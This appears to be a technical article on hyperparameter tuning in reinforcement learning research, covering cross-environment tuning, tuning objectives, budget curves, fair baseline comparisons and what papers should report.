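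Researchers also commonly tune a single new hyperparameter on a subset of games. *Faster Deep Reinforcement Learning with Slower Online Network* (2021) added a term to DQN-style agents, tuned its coefficient with a small random search on six games, and used the chosen value on all 55. If the six are among the 55, the overall average mixes tuning games with test games. A term that gained an average of 30 points on the six tuning games and nothing elsewhere would still raise the overall average by about 3 points. Reporting the other 49 games separately would be better.

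Choosing one configuration across all the environments is stricter than tuning separately in each, but it still has no held-out test, because the same environments are used to select the configuration and to evaluate it. Only subset tuning holds out some environments, which leaves very few for choosing the configuration.

### A benchmark with one configuration for all

Patterson and colleagues turned the third practice into a fixed procedure, the Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark (CHS). The published version, *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024), replaces "Setting" with "Tuning" in the benchmark's name.

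1. Train every configuration in every environment on a few seeds.
2. Replace each return with the share of all results in that environment, from every algorithm and configuration, that it beats. A return that beats a quarter of them becomes 0.25.
3. Average these scores across environments and pick the configuration with the highest average.
4. Train that configuration on many more seeds in each environment, for example 100, and report those results.

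The score that comes out is close to the cross-environment tuned score in the sensitivity metric of Adkins and colleagues.

Patterson and colleagues tested the procedure on six small tasks with four algorithms: DQN, a close relative called DeepQ that does not limit the influence of large errors, and two methods without neural networks, Q-learning and Expected Sarsa. They trained every configuration on 250 seeds and treated the resulting ranking of the algorithms as correct. Then they simulated 10,000 papers by drawing a few of the stored runs for each configuration. The table shows how often tuning separately in each environment led to the wrong ranking in a simulated paper.

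| Environment | 3 seeds | 10 seeds | 30 seeds | 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

With the CHS and three tuning seeds, all 10,000 simulated papers found the correct overall order, with Expected Sarsa first and DQN last.

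This comparison favors the CHS. An overall order across six tasks is easier to get right than the order in each task. The CHS papers also retrained the chosen configuration on 250 seeds, while the others apparently did no retraining. Patterson and colleagues report that the CHS took 1,762 hours of processor time and separate tuning with ten seeds took 2,208. By their timings, 1,100 of the CHS's hours went into retraining, while all 2,208 hours of separate tuning went into the search. Separate tuning with three seeds and the same retraining would also take 1,762 hours, and it would have been a fairer comparison.

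The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark (CHS), which requires an algorithm to use the same hyperparameters in every environment, did not change the ranking of algorithms in its paper's main example. However, DeepQ failed on Cliff World and Lunar Lander only under the CHS, because its best shared configuration performed poorly on those two tasks and well on the other four. In some simulated papers, sharing settings across environments lowered an algorithm's score in an environment by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

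The CHS has a clearer advantage when there are few seeds. Patterson and colleagues measured how far the true performance of the chosen configuration fell short of the best available choice. They call this loss "bias", though it doesn't measure how much the winning score is inflated. For DQN with ten seeds or fewer, the loss was several times larger with separate tuning than with the CHS, which averages more runs for each configuration. With three seeds and six environments, each score averages 18 runs instead of 3, so if all environments are equally noisy, the standard error is smaller by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. The smaller loss doesn't mean better agents, because it is measured against the best shared configuration, which is a lower standard than the best configuration for each environment.

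The same data allowed a test of subset tuning. Each simulated paper tuned on two of the six environments, chosen at random, with 100 seeds per configuration, and evaluated on all six. The ranking of the algorithms varied greatly between papers, and DQN with settings tuned on other tasks was likely to do worse than random play in Lunar Lander. Using two of six very different tasks is a harsh version of subset tuning. Atari games share a screen and a joystick, so five of them may represent the rest better.

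Patterson and colleagues also applied the CHS to an old disagreement about DDPG, which explores by adding noise to its actions. Some researchers preferred drifting noise, which keeps a robot's arm pushing one way for a while, to noise that is independent at every step. In a test of 36 configurations on 28 simulated control tasks, drifting noise did better on only 10 tasks, and the overall difference was negligible. They consider the debate settled, and it is for people who use one configuration everywhere, but drifting noise could still help somebody who tunes it for a particular robot.

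### From short training to long, and from game to game

The large Atari study by Obando-Ceron and colleagues directly tests whether hyperparameter values that work well under one set of conditions still work well under another. Its two agents were DER, the retuned Rainbow that had beaten SimPLe, and DrQ(ε), a variant of DQN. Both were designed for the benchmark of 100,000 actions, or 400,000 frames of play. The researchers trained them for that long and also for 40 million frames, a hundred times longer, with five seeds per setting. A short run took two to four hours and a long one took one to two days, which explains why people would like to tune on short runs.

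Every hyperparameter's score for retuning between the two agents was below 0.5 out of 1. The rankings changed more between short and long training than between the two agents. Apart from the small constant in the optimiser, the setting that most needed retuning was the *update period*, the number of steps between network updates.

This matches what practitioners had already done by hand. Rainbow, designed for long training, updates its network every four steps, while DER updates at every step. Over 100,000 actions, that gives Rainbow about 25,000 updates and DER about 100,000. Updating more often helps when experience is scarce because the agent learns more from each piece of it. Each schedule is tuned to a length of training, which readers can't see from results reported at only one length.

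Batch sizes ranked in opposite orders on Kangaroo and Gopher. Because of such differences, Obando-Ceron and colleagues doubt the practice of tuning on three to five games and then reporting results on the full suite. They also suggest that no single set of hyperparameter choices will perform strongly in all environments.

The experiment tested too few settings to support "never", because some untested combination might do well in every game. Dividing 108,000 runs by two agents, 26 games and five seeds gives about 415 settings per agent and game, over both training lengths. Trying just two values for each of 12 hyperparameters would require 4,096 combinations. The doubts about tuning on a handful of games are better supported, since a batch size chosen on games like Kangaroo would be a poor guide to games like Gopher.

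### The number the tuner maximises

Tuning can also fit settings to the performance measure. A tuner ranks configurations only by its objective, so it will pick the one that scores highest even if that configuration does worse on things the objective leaves out. In this invented example, algorithms A and B steer a delivery robot, and each has two configurations.

| Configuration | Average return during learning | Final return | Collisions per episode |
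|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 80 | 90 | 2 |
| A2 | 60 | 115 | 4 |
| B1 | 75 | 85 | 0 |
| B2 | 50 | 120 | 8 |

If the tuner maximises the average return during learning, it picks A1 and B1. If it maximises the final return, it picks A2 and B2. Suppose the paper reports the final return in both cases. A wins by 90 to 85 after the first search, and B wins by 120 to 115 after the second. The winner changes only because the tuning objective does, since the algorithms, the environment and the reported measure are the same and there is no noise.

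A safety cost can reverse the order more than once. Let the objective be the final return minus a penalty for each collision:

| Penalty per collision | Best A | Best B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A2: 111 | B2: 112 | B |
| 5 | A2: 95 | B1: 85 | A |
| 10 | A2: 75 | B1: 85 | B |

If the tuner uses a limit of two collisions instead of a penalty, it picks A1 and B1, and A wins 90 to 85. A tuner can also treat return and collisions as two objectives and keep every configuration that no other beats on both. Here it would keep all four, and a person would still have to choose among them. A claim that one agent is both better and safe should therefore state the penalty or limit and give evidence that both searches used it.

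The choice between mean and worst case matters in practice too. When Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on Cartpole with four learning rates, a rate of about 0.001 produced the best single runs, about 0.002 the highest average, and about 0.008 the best worst-case result. The rate of about 0.001 suits someone who wants one excellent policy and can discard the failures. For a medical device that learns while in use, about 0.008 makes more sense.

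Worst-case objectives need many seeds because rare failures can easily be absent from a few runs. The worst result also tends to get worse as seeds are added, so two agents' worst cases are comparable only if both agents have the same number of runs.

### When the simulator is the goal

Tuning an agent on the environment that judges it is reasonable when the aim is to win one particular game or solve one hard search problem. The target distribution then has a single member, and the user wants settings that suit it perfectly. Patterson and colleagues accept this as an exception to their advice against testing many configurations before deployment.

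Luck also matters less here. The researcher needs only one trained policy and can save it, test it on new episodes and reuse it, even if another run with the same configuration would have failed.

Tuning an agent on the environment that judges it is acceptable only if the search counts as part of the method. If a search trains 100 configurations on three seeds for a million steps each, and a final run takes another million, the method used 301 million steps to solve the task. A rival that needs 50 million steps with its default settings needs far fewer steps in total, but a plot of the final run alone would make it look 50 times slower. In *Accounting for Hyperparameter Tuning in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Hakhverdyan (2024) complains that most work on online learning leaves out the steps spent on tuning.

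The defence fails when the simulator stands in for another system. The HalfCheetah agents that cartwheeled until the simulator overflowed had solved the simulated task very well, but their solution would be useless for a robot. For a system such as a data centre's cooling, even a handful of trial configurations may be too many. Patterson and colleagues list the remaining options as using published defaults, tuning on related simulations, or learning a simulator from the system's records and tuning on that. A learned simulator allows any number of trials, but the settings will be tuned partly to its errors.

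### Tuning over a whole lifetime

The conflict is sharpest in *continual* reinforcement learning, where agents are meant to keep learning for as long as they run. Behdin (2026) argues in *Position* that deployed agents should work this way instead of being trained once and then fixed. Researchers usually tune over the agent's whole lifetime, giving every configuration a full-length run and then reporting a full-length run of the best. Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024) object in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can do this with a real system. An operator who wants a controller for the next ten years can't first try each configuration for ten years. Lifetime tuning also removes the hard part of the agent's task, because the experimenter already knows what the environment will do and can pick settings to match.

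Their alternative is to tune on only the first *k* percent of the agent's lifetime and then fix the hyperparameters. They ran DQN for 10 million steps and tuned on the first 100,000, so *k* was 1. In one task, the agent catches falling objects, and the environment swaps two entries in the agent's observations every 10,000 steps. The other task is an endless version of pole balancing whose rules stay the same.

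In both the catching task and pole balancing, the agents tuned on 1% of their lifetime learned quickly and then deteriorated. The short tuning window favoured settings that produced fast early learning. In the catching task it led to a learning rate of 0.001, against 0.0001 for lifetime tuning, and in pole balancing to random actions 1% of the time instead of 10%. The pole-balancing environment stays the same throughout, so the decline there came from settings that suited only a short run, rather than from a later change in the environment.

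Mesbahi and colleagues tried tuning for average performance over the tuning window, performance in its last tenth, and the worst result across seeds. None of these objectives prevented the collapse, although the worst-case objective did somewhat better in the catching task. Longer tuning windows did help.

The tuning window also affects comparisons between algorithms. Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025) report in the published version of *Position* that all the algorithms did equally well with lifetime tuning. When they limited tuning to a fraction of the lifetime, recent algorithms designed for continual learning beat the standard ones, a difference that lifetime tuning had hidden.

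A 1% tuning window is too strict a test when an operator has records from earlier installations or a decent simulator. The length of the window also affects the results in ways that are hard to predict. In a grid world where the values of some objects flip every 150,000 steps, Mesbahi and colleagues tried several fixes for DQN with windows from 1% to 20%. Layer normalisation did fairly well with the shortest window and worst with the longest, while a modified activation function did badly with the shortest and improved with longer ones. With the 20% window, the agent saw each version of the rewards exactly once during tuning.

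## What counts as equal tuning, and when it changes the ranking

"We tuned both algorithms equally" can mean at least five things, and the choice among them can change which algorithm ranks first. Researchers can disagree about how much tuning each algorithm should get even when they agree on the environments, the length of training and the performance measure.

### Five meanings of "equal"

The easiest rule to follow is to use the same values for every hyperparameter that the algorithms share. In the experiments by Henderson and colleagues, a shared network size would have decided much of the result, because PPO failed with the large network and TRPO did not. The rule looks safer when the new algorithm is the old one plus a single component, since nothing else differs. But the component may shift the best settings, as in this invented example of average returns:

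| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 500 | 700 | 600 |
| With the new component | 400 | 650 | 750 |

If the researcher keeps the learning rate at 0.0003 because it suits the original version, the component seems to lower the score by 50 points. With both versions at 0.001, it seems to raise the score by 150. When each version uses its own best learning rate, the component raises the score by 50.

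Another rule is to run every algorithm with its default settings. Patterson and colleagues consider this reasonable for comparing two code-bases, which may be all that a practitioner wants, but it doesn't compare the algorithms behind them. Defaults also vary in quality. Omi and colleagues derived new defaults for six offline algorithms by pooling the best 10% of trials from other environments and taking the median of each hyperparameter. On 25 held-out environments, the interquartile mean (IQM) was 0.47 with the defaults of a popular library, 0.70 with the new ones and 0.93 with full tuning. The library's defaults fell in the region where most good values lie 33% to 63% of the time, depending on the algorithm, compared with 52% to 63% for values drawn at random from the search range. For at least one algorithm, a random value was therefore more likely than the default to fall in that region.

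Patterson and colleagues treat giving each algorithm the same number of trials as the minimum for equal tuning. If one algorithm has a single hyperparameter and gets six values, an algorithm with two should get six combinations, such as three values of one and two of the other. If an automatic tuner runs the search, they recommend using the same number of iterations, steps and seeds for both algorithms. They also say that no precise procedure makes a comparison perfectly fair.

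Giving each agent equal compute is different from giving each the same number of trials, because some agents need more compute per trial. In the experiments by Tanaka and Mahmood, a PPO run took 10 million environment steps and a TD-MPC run took 500,000, so a budget of 100 million steps would allow 10 PPO trials or 200 TD-MPC trials. A budget in GPU-hours would give another ratio, which would depend on the implementation. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, timed CQL, an offline algorithm, in several libraries. A run of a million updates took 204 minutes in one well-known library and just under 10 in their own. Ten hours on the same GPU would allow 2 complete trials with the slow code and 61 with the fast code.

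Most people probably want equal tuning to make both searches equally likely to find a good configuration. That requires equally good search spaces, which nobody can check without already knowing where the good configurations are.

### Fifty trials for two hyperparameters or for eight

Suppose algorithm A has two hyperparameters, algorithm B has eight, and each gets 50 TPE trials. Half of every hyperparameter's range works, and a configuration is good only if all its values are in the working halves. Then 1 in 4 of A's configurations is good (0.5²), but only 1 in 256 of B's (0.5⁸). Fifty random trials would almost certainly find a good configuration for A but would have only an 18% chance of finding one for B. For a 95% chance, A needs 11 random trials and B needs 766.

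TPE can beat these odds only if configurations with more correct values tend to score higher, so that it can gradually move towards the good region. If every configuration with a wrong value fails equally badly, the scores can't guide the search until the first success. Even when the scores are informative, Optuna's good group has only five members after 50 trials, which is very few for working out the best values of eight hyperparameters.

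One could give B more trials, say 25 per hyperparameter. With 200 random trials its chance rises to 54%, but the search takes four times as many trials as A's, and anyone who later tunes B for a new task will need that many too. One could instead freeze six of B's hyperparameters, but the result then depends on which six are frozen and at what values. In the PPO experiment by Adkins and colleagues, the ranking changed with the number of hyperparameters tuned.

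The number of hyperparameters may also be a poor guide to how hard the search is. If only two of B's eight affect the score, 1 in 4 of its configurations is good, as with A, and 50 trials are as likely to find a good one for B as for A. Most of the algorithms Omi and colleagues tested come close to this case, but the important hyperparameters often changed between datasets, so dropping the others from the search in advance is risky.

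### The designer's curse

People who invent an algorithm know it better than anyone else. They have spent months tuning it and may have dropped the environments where it did badly, while giving the baselines much less attention. Patterson and colleagues call this the *designer's curse*. In their example, a researcher compares a simple new agent with DQN on Lunar Lander, using DQN settings tuned for another environment. The new agent appears much better, but retuning DQN for Lunar Lander improves it so much that the first comparison turns out to be misleading.

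Unequal tuning is most misleading when a paper claims that a new algorithm fixes a weakness in an older one. One working configuration is enough to show that the new algorithm can succeed, but to show that the baseline fails, the researcher has to rule out other reasonable configurations that might have worked. The baseline therefore needs a longer search than the new algorithm, but it often gets less tuning in practice.

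Patterson and colleagues suggest testing in environments where the baseline's creators reported good results, using the creators' own settings. The creators presumably worked hard on those settings, so their bias helps the baseline. They also suggest handicapping one's own algorithm, for instance with a smaller network. If it still wins, its advantage under equal conditions is probably at least as large. This works only if the change actually hurts the algorithm, and a smaller network helped PPO on Hopper in the study by Henderson and colleagues.

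Giving each algorithm the same number of TPE trials removes one source of bias from the comparison. A researcher tuning by hand may keep trying new settings for a favourite algorithm and give up early on a baseline. TPE runs for a number of trials fixed in advance and applies the same rule to both algorithms' scores when choosing new settings.

But a person still chooses the search space, using what they know about the algorithm. Say two algorithms have three hyperparameters each, and the good values of each hyperparameter span a factor of 10. After months of pilot runs, the inventor gives the new algorithm ranges of exactly that width, and gives the baseline ranges that span a factor of 100,000. On a logarithmic scale, every configuration of the new algorithm is now good, compared with 1 in 125 for the baseline. The ten random trials that TPE starts with have an 8% chance of including a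 good baseline configuration, and even 50 random trials would have only a 33% chance. A range too narrow to include the good values is worse still, because TPE never proposes anything outside the range, however many trials it runs.

To check whether their search ranges were too narrow, Omi and colleagues looked at whether their best trials lay unusually close to the edges. For the median algorithm, the share of trials with at least one value near an edge was only 0.1 percentage points higher among the top 10% than among all trials. For CQL, the worst case, it was 4.8 points higher. This check can't detect ranges that are too wide, because good trials then lie well inside them. *Best Practices*, a recipe from the AutoML groups in Freiburg, Hannover and Tübingen, recommends tuning all hyperparameters over wide ranges unless better knowledge is available. This guards against missing good values,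 but it makes the search harder for algorithms with many hyperparameters.

Jackson and colleagues avoid the problem of matching search spaces by defining a method in offline learning as an algorithm plus a sampling range for each hyperparameter, which must stay the same for every dataset. The method's own score suffers if a range is so wide that tuning is slow, or so narrow that the method fails on some datasets. A method's inventors can still choose its ranges after looking at the benchmark, so the definition doesn't remove their advantage there.

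### Should ease of tuning count?

In the hard case, we treated B's eight hyperparameters as a handicap that a fair comparison should correct, but one can argue that B really is harder to tune and that the comparison should reflect this. Someone who can run only 50 trials will usually end up with a bad agent from B, however good its best configuration is. For this reason, Jordan and colleagues scored algorithms with random configurations instead of tuned ones.

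The right view depends on what a paper claims. If it claims that a new component improves learning, a badly tuned baseline is an error in the experiment. If it recommends an algorithm to practitioners, the results should account for the effort of tuning.

It also matters whether good settings carry over to new tasks. If one configuration of B works nearly everywhere, a single laboratory can run 766 trials and publish the settings for everyone else to use. But if B needs new settings for each task, every user has to run a search. The sensitivity metric Φ measures how much performance is lost by not retuning for each task. A difficult search is therefore a lasting disadvantage mainly for algorithms with high sensitivity.

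### Performance as a function of budget

Instead of arguing about the right number of trials, researchers can report results for many. With random search, the calculation is short. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a random configuration scores at most *x*. The best of *n* independent trials scores at most *x* only if all *n* do, so

$$P(\text{best of } n \leq x) = F(x)^n$$

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the expected best score is

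$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \int_0^1 \left(1 - F(x)^n\right) dx$$

To apply this to the hard case, suppose that A scores 0.80 with its good configurations and 0.50 with the rest, while B scores 0.95 and 0.40, all without noise. The expected best scores are then

$$A(n) = 0.80 - 0.30 \times \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^n \qquad B(n) = 0.95 - 0.55 \times \left(\tfrac{255}{256}\right)^n$$

| Trials | 1 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
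|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

B overtakes A at 332 trials. A paper that gives each algorithm 50 trials would report that A is far better, and one that gives each 500 would report that B is better. Both papers would have tuned the algorithms equally, in the sense that A and B got the same number of trials.

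Nobody has to run a separate search for every point on such a curve. If a researcher has *N* random trials and sorts their scores from lowest ($s_1$) to highest ($s_N$), the expected best of *n* draws with replacement is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \left[\left(\tfrac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\tfrac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

For scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, this gives 0.55 for one trial and about 0.69 for two.

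When scores are noisy, maximisation bias also pushes the curve up, so the curve should show how the chosen configuration performs on test seeds. The formulas don't apply to TPE because its trials depend on each other. Shuffling them would put late proposals, which depend on earlier results, at the start of the search. A curve for TPE requires averaging several complete searches at each number of trials.

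### Counting test episodes

Jackson and colleagues developed a budget curve for offline learning, where the expensive part is usually not training but trying out the trained policies in the real environment. Many papers nevertheless tune with an unlimited number of such tests and don't count them. The protocol counts each test episode:

1. Draw configurations at random from the method's fixed range and train a policy with each. Jackson and colleagues trained 20.
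2. Run every policy for many episodes and store the returns.
3. Pick eight of the policies at random and simulate a search among them with a *bandit*, a rule for dividing a limited number of tries among several options. It tries the policy with the highest optimistic estimate, which is its average return so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the policy gets more episodes. Each try reveals one stored return.
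4. After each try, record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best.
5. Repeat the simulation 500 times and average the curves.

Because step 4 uses the true average, a lucky episode can lead to a bad choice but can't inflate the reported score. The bandit chooses among trained policies, not configurations. This suits offline learning, where the user can deploy the chosen policy without training it again.

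Jackson and colleagues applied the protocol to ten algorithms on nine datasets and found that no method was consistently best. ReBRAC led at some budget on five datasets, and IQL did so on four. Some curves fell before rising. The researchers attributed this to what they call *distractor policies*, which have a lower average return than the best policies but a higher maximum.

An invented example shows how distractors cause a dip in the average return of the policy the bandit chooses. Four policies always return 80, and four distractors return 100 or 20 with equal probability, for an average of 60. After a single episode, the bandit has tried only one policy, which is a distractor half the time, so its choice has an average return of 70. After one episode with each of the eight, there is a 94% chance that at least one distractor has returned 100, in which case the bandit chooses a distractor.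 The average return of its choice therefore falls to about 61, and the bandit needs more episodes to correct the mistake.

The protocol doesn't count training time, so a method that takes ten times as long to train gets the same budget. And since the bandit is run on only eight policies at a time, the curves can't show what a search with 50 configurations would find. Within those limits, the curves can show whether extra hyperparameters are worth having. Jackson and colleagues combined ReBRAC with a component of IQL, which widened the search space. The new method's curve was above ReBRAC's throughout on six of the nine datasets and below it throughout on one. But Jackson and colleagues also invented the new method, so the designer's curse applies to them too.

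*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such curves are valuable but can easily be one-sided. The paper introduced an algorithm for reaching distant goals and tested how much tuning it needed on a simulated four-legged robot, which has to cross a maze with teleporters that send it to random exits. Bae, Hwang and colleagues trained 16 policies for each of 60 configurations and then ran the bandit.

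| Test episodes | Average success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 12–88% |
| 5 | 71% | 30–88% |
| 13 | 76% | 50–88% |
| 35 | 80% | 62–88% |
| 100 | 83% | 63–88% |
| 200 | 84% | 67–88% |

In the paper's main comparison, the algorithm's best configuration has a 90% success rate on this task, but a user who spends 200 test episodes on the search can expect 84%. Bae and colleagues write that a single arbitrary configuration already beats carefully tuned baselines. Its average of 65% is above the best baseline's 53%, but the interval for one episode goes down to 12%, so some users would get much less than 53%.

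The baselines have no curves, only one score each, from earlier publications or from rerunning their code, so readers can't compare the algorithms at equal budgets. Better tuning of the baselines may not change the ranking, since it would have to add about 30 points to the best one.

### Ten algorithms with up to 200 trials each

Omi and colleagues ran the largest study of how tuning changes rankings. They used nearly a million GPU-hours to train 162,864 policies on 114 datasets, half from Atari games and half from continuous control. They ran ten algorithms on the continuous-control datasets and five of those on the Atari datasets. Each algorithm got about 150 to 200 trials per dataset from random search and TPE, whether it had 6 hyperparameters to tune or 12. The researchers tested each policy in 100 episodes and normalised its return so that a random policy scores 0 and the source of the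 recorded data scores 1.

Tuning reversed the ranking of BCQ and IQL, two well-known algorithms that try to avoid actions the recorded data don't cover. BCQ was ahead on 49 continuous-control datasets when Omi and colleagues ran the creators' code with the recommended settings, or with those published for the most similar dataset. After tuning, IQL was ahead by both IQM and the *optimality gap*, the average shortfall from a score of 1.

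The reversal may not be due to tuning alone. The tuned versions used a different library, and Hundal and colleagues had found that implementations of the same algorithm can differ greatly. The 49 datasets appear to be all the continuous-control datasets except the eight in which a point must navigate a maze. Tuned BCQ did best of all on those eight, so including them might well have narrowed IQL's lead.

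Omi and colleagues also found that in continuous control, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials of the search, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to approach the final one. On Atari, the ranking settled within 10 to 25 trials while scores kept rising. They recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise and warn that rankings in continuous control may still change after that.

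The ranking changed late in the search partly because many algorithms were nearly tied. On the 28 datasets from simulated bodies and simple machines, seven of the ten algorithms had an IQM between 1.017 and 1.035, with margins of error of about 0.03 to 0.05, so chance alone could reorder them and lower Kendall's tau. Comparing earlier rankings with the final one is also of limited use, because agreement must be perfect at the last trial whether or not the final ranking is correct.

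The curves use the best score observed so far, which luck inflates. For the leaderboards, Omi and colleagues averaged the top 25% of configurations for each algorithm and dataset, which reduces the inflation considerably. For example, if 200 configurations all have a true average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 between runs, the best single run scores about 155 on average, while the top quarter average about 125.

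When configurations really differ, averaging the top quarter introduces another error, because it rewards algorithms with many good configurations. Suppose algorithm C scores 100 in 10% of its trials and 40 in the rest, while algorithm D scores 90 in 30% of its trials and 40 in the rest. C's best configuration is better than D's, but C's top quarter averages 64 and D's averages 90. People who think ease of tuning should count may welcome this, but the average also depends on the search ranges. If D's search space were doubled by adding only bad values, 15% of random trials would score 90, and D's average would fall from 90 to 70 although the algorithm hadn't changed.

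As a check, Omi and colleagues trained the 95th-percentile configuration for each algorithm and dataset on five seeds, which is close to the two-stage procedure with test seeds. The aggregate scores were nearly identical to those from the top quarter, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.94 by IQM and 0.83 by optimality gap. Luck therefore doesn't seem to have distorted the ranking much, although the two errors in the top-quarter score could partly cancel out.

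In the study, performance varied more across configurations than across seeds in 92% of cases, which supports using a limited budget to test more configurations before adding seeds. This difference disappeared among the best quarter of configurations, so a final comparison between tuned agents still needs repeated runs.

These results all come from offline learning, where a bad configuration can't spoil the data the agent learns from. Rankings might need more trials to settle when the agent collects its own data, but the study can't test this. The study also uses 20,000 test episodes to tune one algorithm on one dataset (200 trials of 100 episodes each), even though offline learning is meant to reduce interaction with the environment. That is a hundred times as many episodes as the longest search in the table from Bae and colleagues.

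Even with equal tuning, the ranking can also depend on the choice of datasets. When Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of 10 continuous-control datasets, another algorithm beat the overall winner by both measures in 25% of the subsets. With subsets of 20 datasets, this happened in 15%. By searching through such subsets, they found a small benchmark for each of three algorithms on which that algorithm came first.

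### When the baseline catches up

Retuning an older algorithm can eliminate a reported advantage, as happened when a retuned Rainbow overtook SimPLe. Recent work on offline reinforcement learning has similar cases involving the simplest baseline, *behaviour cloning*, which copies the recorded actions.

Jackson and colleagues included three model-based algorithms, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, which earlier papers had presented as advances. None of them beat behaviour cloning at any budget on the six datasets that didn't involve locomotion (simulated running or hopping). Their inventors had tested them on locomotion, and Jackson and colleagues drew configurations from the ranges in those papers. The failure is therefore evidence against the methods with their published ranges, but other ranges might work better on the other tasks. Jackson and colleagues attribute part of the failure to settings overfitted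 to locomotion. When they kept MOPO's model but replaced the way it learns a policy, the modified algorithm beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets.

Omi and colleagues report that behaviour cloning, which often ranks near the bottom of published leaderboards, ranked around the middle in continuous control after tuning. On Atari, a version that copies only the better episodes came first, with an IQM of 0.99, and plain behaviour cloning came second, with 0.95. CQL, a more elaborate algorithm, reached 0.91. The margins of error are around 0.1, so the order of these three is uncertain. The Atari data came from a single expert policy per game, which is ideal for copying. Behaviour cloning would probably do worse with data of mixed quality.

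A critic who runs 200 tuning trials on the old algorithm but leaves the new one at its published settings makes the original mistake in reverse, and the old algorithm may win because of the extra search. The win would still show that the reported advantage depended on the baseline's settings. To find out which algorithm is better after 200 trials of tuning, the critic has to retune both.

### What to report

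Most of these problems are visible to readers if a paper includes the following:

- **Search spaces.** The range and scale of every tuned hyperparameter, the values of those left fixed, and where the ranges came from. Readers also need to know whether any of the best values lay at the edge of a range.
- **Tuner.** Its name, version and settings, including the number of random trials at the start and any rule for stopping trials early.
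- **Budget.** Trials, seeds per trial, environment steps and GPU-hours for each algorithm, with an estimate of the pilot runs. *Best Practices* advises setting the limits before the search and applying them to every method.
- **Selection.** The tuning objective and the rule for picking the final configuration.
- **Seeds.** Which seeds served for tuning and which for testing. In a robotics competition that *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (2026) describes, the rules forbid tuning on the published seeds, and the organisers rerun the top entries on unpublished ones before they give out awards.
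- **Results at several budgets.** A curve for the baselines as well as the new algorithm, or at least scores for a short and a long search.
- **Raw results.** The chosen configurations and the scores of all trials, including those that crashed, so that others can draw the curves themselves.
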